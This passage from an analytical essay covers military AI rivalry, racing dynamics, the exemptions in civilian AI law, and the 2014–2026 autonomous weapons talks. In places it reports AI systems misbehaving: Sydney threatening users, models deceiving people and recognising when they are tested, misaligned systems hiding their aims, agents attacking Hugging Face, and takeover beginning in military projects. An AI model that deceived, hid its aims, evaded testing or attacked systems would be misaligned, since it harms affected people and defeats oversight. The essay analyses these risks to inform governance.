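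In his February statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue, probably more than the whole military contract was worth, by refusing to let firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party use Claude. He also supported controls on chip exports, to preserve the lead of the United States and other democracies. He had reason to stress his patriotism during a quarrel with the Defense Department, but the lost revenue suggests that rivalry with China, and not only money, affected what the company was willing to do.

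Companies outside defence have hurried at the expense of safety. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside describe a corporate AI race alongside the military one. When Microsoft launched its AI search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today". Within weeks its chatbot, which became known as Sydney, had threatened users. They also cite Ford and Boeing. Under pressure from foreign carmakers, Ford planned the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a collision. Boeing hurried to match a new aircraft from Airbus, and two crashes of the resulting plane killed 346 people. These cases were chosen because they ended badly, so they don't show how often competition causes disasters, but they do show that it can do so without a military rival.

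The racing model doesn't require a military motive. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies it to competing firms without changing its logic. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the income from an AI market in proportion to their speed. A team that ignores safety is faster, but it earns nothing from a round if customers find out. Commercial competition can therefore penalise carelessness that would go unpunished in a secret weapons programme. But this works only if customers discover the problem before a disaster, and they would have little chance of doing so if a misaligned system hid its aims.

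Enmity is probably lower between companies than between hostile states. A company director who understood that a disaster could kill everyone would much rather see a competitor succeed than have that happen. In the two-team example, an enmity of 0.2 or less removed the danger, so an informed and moderate commercial race might be fairly safe. But many directors may not believe in the danger, or may think their competitors are even less careful than they are.

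### What would remain without military rivalry

Suppose that commercial competition alone gives two developers an enmity of 0.5 and that military rivalry raises it to 1. With a lead of 0.2, ending the military rivalry would lower the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%. Military rivalry would then be a large risk factor, but disaster could happen without it. If commercial enmity were only 0.2, ending the military rivalry would remove the danger entirely, so a catastrophe in that race would depend on the rivalry.

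Existential risk as a whole would depend on military rivalry in this way only if every purely commercial race were mild enough to be safe and developers were also safe without competition. There is no good evidence for either condition, and a company with no competitors could still misunderstand its own system. The indirect link therefore supports the claim that military competition is a risk factor for existential catastrophe, including catastrophes caused by civilian systems. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody has measured how much military rivalry speeds up development or how much safety developers give up as a result.

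The link depends on what governments fear as well as what their armies do. Two governments could both honor an agreement to give up every military use of machine learning and still race for advanced AI because each suspected the other of planning to break it.

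## How law and diplomacy separate and join the two concerns

Governments mostly deal with advanced AI and military AI separately. Laws and expert bodies for civilian AI leave out armed forces, while diplomats discuss autonomous weapons under a treaty on conventional arms. Some dangers, such as a race between governments to build advanced AI, involve both, and it isn't always clear who would be responsible for addressing them.

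### What the civilian rules leave out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, one of the most detailed laws on AI, exempts systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even if a private company runs them (Article 2(3)). Under Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the Act still applies to systems sold for both military and civilian purposes and to military systems used for civilian work.

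Selling an AI system to a defence ministry does not exempt a company from the EU AI Act if it also sells that system to European hospitals. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Recital 110's examples of these risks include models that copy themselves and unintended problems in controlling models that do not follow human intentions. European law therefore already treats loss of control as something a civilian company might cause.

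The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the treaty. Article 3(2) lets governments exempt work that protects their national security, provided they respect international law and democratic institutions.

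In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel and a regular meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Resolution 79/325, which contains their terms of reference, limits both to the non-military domain.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on only general-purpose AI and the new risks that come with it. These risks include loss of control, cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. A drone whose only AI is a program for recognising gas tanks falls outside that scope, whoever flies it.

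### Why negotiators leave armed forces out

Some negotiators had little choice but to leave military AI out of their agreements. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from the organisation's work, so its AI convention could hardly have covered it. Recital 24 of the AI Act also gives a reason of principle for the exclusion, that international law is a more suitable framework for AI that armed forces use in war.

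Excluding military issues also makes it easier to reach an agreement. Aguirre noted in 2020 that institutions working on AI governance, such as the OECD and international standards bodies, tend to exclude them for this reason. A government might accept rules for a company's chatbot but refuse to sign anything that let foreigners ask about its weapons. Aguirre objected that national interest and military power would be central to the most disastrous kind of AI race, so these institutions avoid the issues that matter most.

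None of these reasons depends on whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe without military use, so the legal separation is not evidence that the two risks are independent. It does show that governments can regulate the risk of companies losing control of AI without first agreeing on what their armies may do with it.

The exclusions leave a gap for AI that armed forces build solely for their own use. Turchin and Denkenberger thought an AI takeover would most probably begin in a military project, but such a project would fall outside both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. Its managers would not have to report serious incidents to European regulators, and the UN panel has no mandate to study it. International humanitarian law would still apply, but it mainly governs how people conduct hostilities, and a misaligned planning system might have nothing to do with any attack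 until it was too late to correct the system.

The talks on autonomous weapons don't fill this gap, because they leave out military software that doesn't select and attack targets. The declaration on responsible military use of AI that the United States launched in 2023 covers more uses, but it is voluntary.

### Talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

The weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive injury or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 parties can add a protocol for each new type of weapon, and a protocol binds only the countries that join it. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in war. But they have not added a protocol since 2003, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), published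 in a newsletter from the campaign group Lex International. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and that the parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 the parties asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument could be a binding treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so countries that disagreed about which to adopt could all accept the wording. The Dutch government's briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* explains that this was the group's first three-year mandate and that the parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025. According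 to a UN transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing on the official documents. The experts described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. They excluded attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out decides the specific target and the timing. It is unclear whether the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would count, because people had chosen the service station.

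The experts also agreed that responsibility for using a weapon can never pass to the machine. They agreed that armed forces should keep these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and be able to stop them where feasible. Armed forces should also guard against biased data and people's tendency to trust machines too readily.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, pointed out that these elements mostly repeat general principles of existing law. It wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour nobody can predict. A ban on unpredictable weapons is the part of the weapons talks most closely related to the fear that people will lose control of advanced AI. According to the ICRC, this ban had broad support but was left out of the final text.

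Most governments wanted to go further. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee to call for negotiations under the CCW. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries, including China, abstained. The committee can pass a resolution by majority, but it cannot make the parties to the CCW negotiate.

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for a review conference, which they hold every five years. Several proposals were on the table:

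| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the conference's committees | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
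| What the conference decided | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could update a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also thought that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven countries replied that negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements while writing the protocol, without first discussing them all again.

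The conference could not adopt its agenda or rules of procedure. It ended in the early hours of 21 November with a decision that avoided the word "negotiate", to which some delegations had objected. Participants instead agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will work by consensus and recommend in 2028 whether the result should be a binding protocol.

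Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, called the result "an empty agreement" in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) and urged frustrated countries to move the issue to a forum where the majority could decide.

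Tegmark was slightly unfair to the decision, because the experts now have to write an instrument instead of a list of elements, and to finish sooner than the United States proposed. But he was right about the main problem. The decision doesn't commit anyone to a binding rule, and any CCW party that opposes one, such as the United States or Russia, can block a recommendation for it in 2028.

Even the strongest proposal would have affected existential risk only indirectly, because it would not have regulated how companies or armies train advanced AI. A good protocol could still make drone massacres less likely and reduce the danger that unpredictable weapons would escalate a war.

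### Where the two concerns meet

The United States and China have agreed on at least one limit to military AI. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement was not a treaty and set up no inspections. It addresses only the most direct of the six routes to nuclear war that Maas and colleagues describe, and it would not prevent a false warning.

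The two governments began broader talks in 2026. On 25 September, after a summit between Xi and President Trump, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The different names may reflect different ideas about what the talks are for.

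An incident channel could be useful for both concerns. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its agents were probably responsible. If an American company's agents had attacked China's defence ministry, China might have spent that week assuming that the United States had ordered it. A civilian company's loss of control over its agents could then have led to a military crisis. Fast communication would help only if the American government knew what had happened, so the channel also depends on companies monitoring their own systems.

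Speakers at the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, raised both concerns, although the Dialogue's mandate is non-military. "My main concern is with 'lethal autonomous weapon systems,'" Guterres said, according to the news site Common Dreams. He was talking about weapons that do what their users intend, and wanted international law to ban machines that take lives without human control. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, talked about systems that might not do what their users intend. He said tests had shown that leading AI models could deceive people and recognise when someone was testing them.

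The ICRC joined the concerns more directly after the November conference, arguing that AI's growing ability to operate outside the control of developers, testers and users made limits on autonomous weapons more urgent, as Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas ante los avances* (2026) reports. The connection is sensible, because if developers cannot reliably control an AI system on their own computers, officers have little reason to expect to control a similar system in a weapon. But most of today's autonomous drones run much simpler software, so we can learn little about them from evidence about language models.

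Some campaigners use the language of existential risk more loosely. Before the conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch referred to "the existential dangers posed by autonomous weapons systems" in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with other groups. The specific dangers in the statement are unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and a lack of accountability. These are serious reasons for a treaty, but none of them would end humanity's control over its future.

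### Weapons treaties as practice for advanced AI

Aguirre argued that even people who worry only about existential risk should care about the weapons talks, because governing autonomous weapons would be practice for governing advanced AI. In both cases, rivals may race each other, secrecy makes it hard to build trust, and people may be unable to predict or stop what they have built. The danger comes from incompetence in early systems and from competence in later ones. A weapons agreement would give governments experience in deciding together what to delegate to machines. It would also show that rivals can avoid a race when everyone would lose from it.

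Aguirre thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place for military powers to start. Most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, the public disliked them, and few companies were yet making money from the kinds a treaty might ban.

One reader of the essay disagreed with almost every step. The reader argued that if the aim is to develop advanced AI safely, banning autonomous weapons would remove a chance to practise making dangerous systems safe. The reader also doubted that the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, had taught anyone much about coordinating on advanced AI. The reader added that defence companies could easily become a powerful lobby for autonomous weapons, that an agreement would become harder to reach as the weapons became more useful in battle, and that civilian AI or supercomputing might be easier to agree on.

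Aguirre replied that hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon, so engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal ones. He preferred to compare a weapons agreement with the Biological Weapons Convention, from which he thought governments had learned something about managing dangerous technology. He also argued that an easy agreement on civilian matters would prove little, because the point was to show that countries could agree on something their armed forces cared about.

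The reply about civilian agreements is persuasive. The comparison with biological weapons is more awkward for Aguirre, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. For advanced AI, governments may need a way to check each other's compliance from the start.

There is no autonomous weapons treaty yet, so nobody can say whether one would be a useful precedent. But the November outcome is evidence against Aguirre's claim that autonomous weapons were an easy place to start. The public and most governments still supported a treaty, but that was not enough to overcome opposition from a few military powers, at least under a consensus rule. Løvold reports that 94% of British respondents supported a treaty in a survey by Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one.

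The reader's prediction that an agreement would become harder to reach as the weapons became more useful has held up better. Russia and Ukraine have since shown how useful drones are, and Russia is among the countries resisting binding rules. This doesn't prove that usefulness caused the resistance, because the United States and Russia might have opposed a treaty anyway.

The outcome does not show that an agreement on advanced AI is hopeless, even though the supposedly easy case has failed. A government with obedient autonomous weapons gains an advantage over its enemies, whereas one that builds an uncontrollable AI system also endangers itself. Governments that believe in this danger have a selfish reason to accept limits, even if they distrust each other. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons fits this pattern because neither the United States nor China would benefit if a machine started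 a nuclear war by mistake. The two countries also began their talks on AI without first practising on a weapons treaty, so practice may help but is not essential.

If countries follow Tegmark's advice and negotiate outside the CCW, they will probably produce a treaty that the main military powers do not join. The Ottawa Treaty was negotiated this way in 1997, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could still reduce the number of countries that use them and increase the stigma of using them. An agreement on advanced AI that left out the United States and China would be much less valuable, because those countries have most of the leading developers and a single uncontrollable system might be enough for a catastrophe. A weapons treaty without the major powers would therefore be poor practice for the agreement that matters most to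 people who fear advanced AI.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from weapons

Others object that existential risk gets too much attention. Jacobin illustrated its interview with Sparrow with a photograph of military drones, and complained in the caption that debates about whether AI will kill everyone overlook the weapons that kill people now. That complaint came from the magazine, while Sparrow warned in the interview that machines would take over more and more decisions about targets "unless people band together to stop it".

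The argument has some force because a minister who spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for drones. Existential risk is also a more dramatic subject, and it may suit governments and arms manufacturers if the public thinks the danger from AI lies in the future. Guterres faced a similar complaint when he urged governments at the Global Dialogue not to wait for an atrocity before banning autonomous weapons. A social media user objected that Israel was already using AI to commit one, according to Common Dreams.

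But concern about one danger can also increase concern about another. The ICRC cited the possibility that AI will escape its makers' control as a reason to limit weapons immediately. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned on both subjects since 2015. On 28 September 2026 it published both a demand for limits on self-improving AI and a report on government leaders calling for a weapons treaty. Three days after it condemned Anthropic for racing towards self-improving AI, Tegmark attacked the outcome in Geneva. The institute is unusual in working on both subjects, so its example doesn't show that other organisations or newspapers can do the same.

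*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best direct evidence, from three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

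These results count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. They are weaker evidence about weapons, because that debate centres on immediate harms such as biased algorithms, not deaths in war. The experiments also measured people's opinions after they had read a few headlines, whereas an editor with space for one article about AI, or a charity with money for one campaign, has to choose which concern to address.

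Diplomatic support for a weapons treaty grew along with fears of advanced AI. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research. The vote of 163 countries came in October 2026, a few weeks after Jacobin described panic about AI as reaching "a fever pitch". Support might have grown faster without the panic, but there is no sign that governments stopped paying attention to weapons.

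The countries that resisted negotiations in Geneva knew exactly what they were resisting, and the consensus rule let them prevail over a large majority. Less talk of extinction would have changed neither fact, so lack of attention does not explain the outcome there either. If the two concerns compete anywhere in diplomacy, it is probably in small foreign ministries, where the same few officials may have to follow both the weapons talks and the Global Dialogue.
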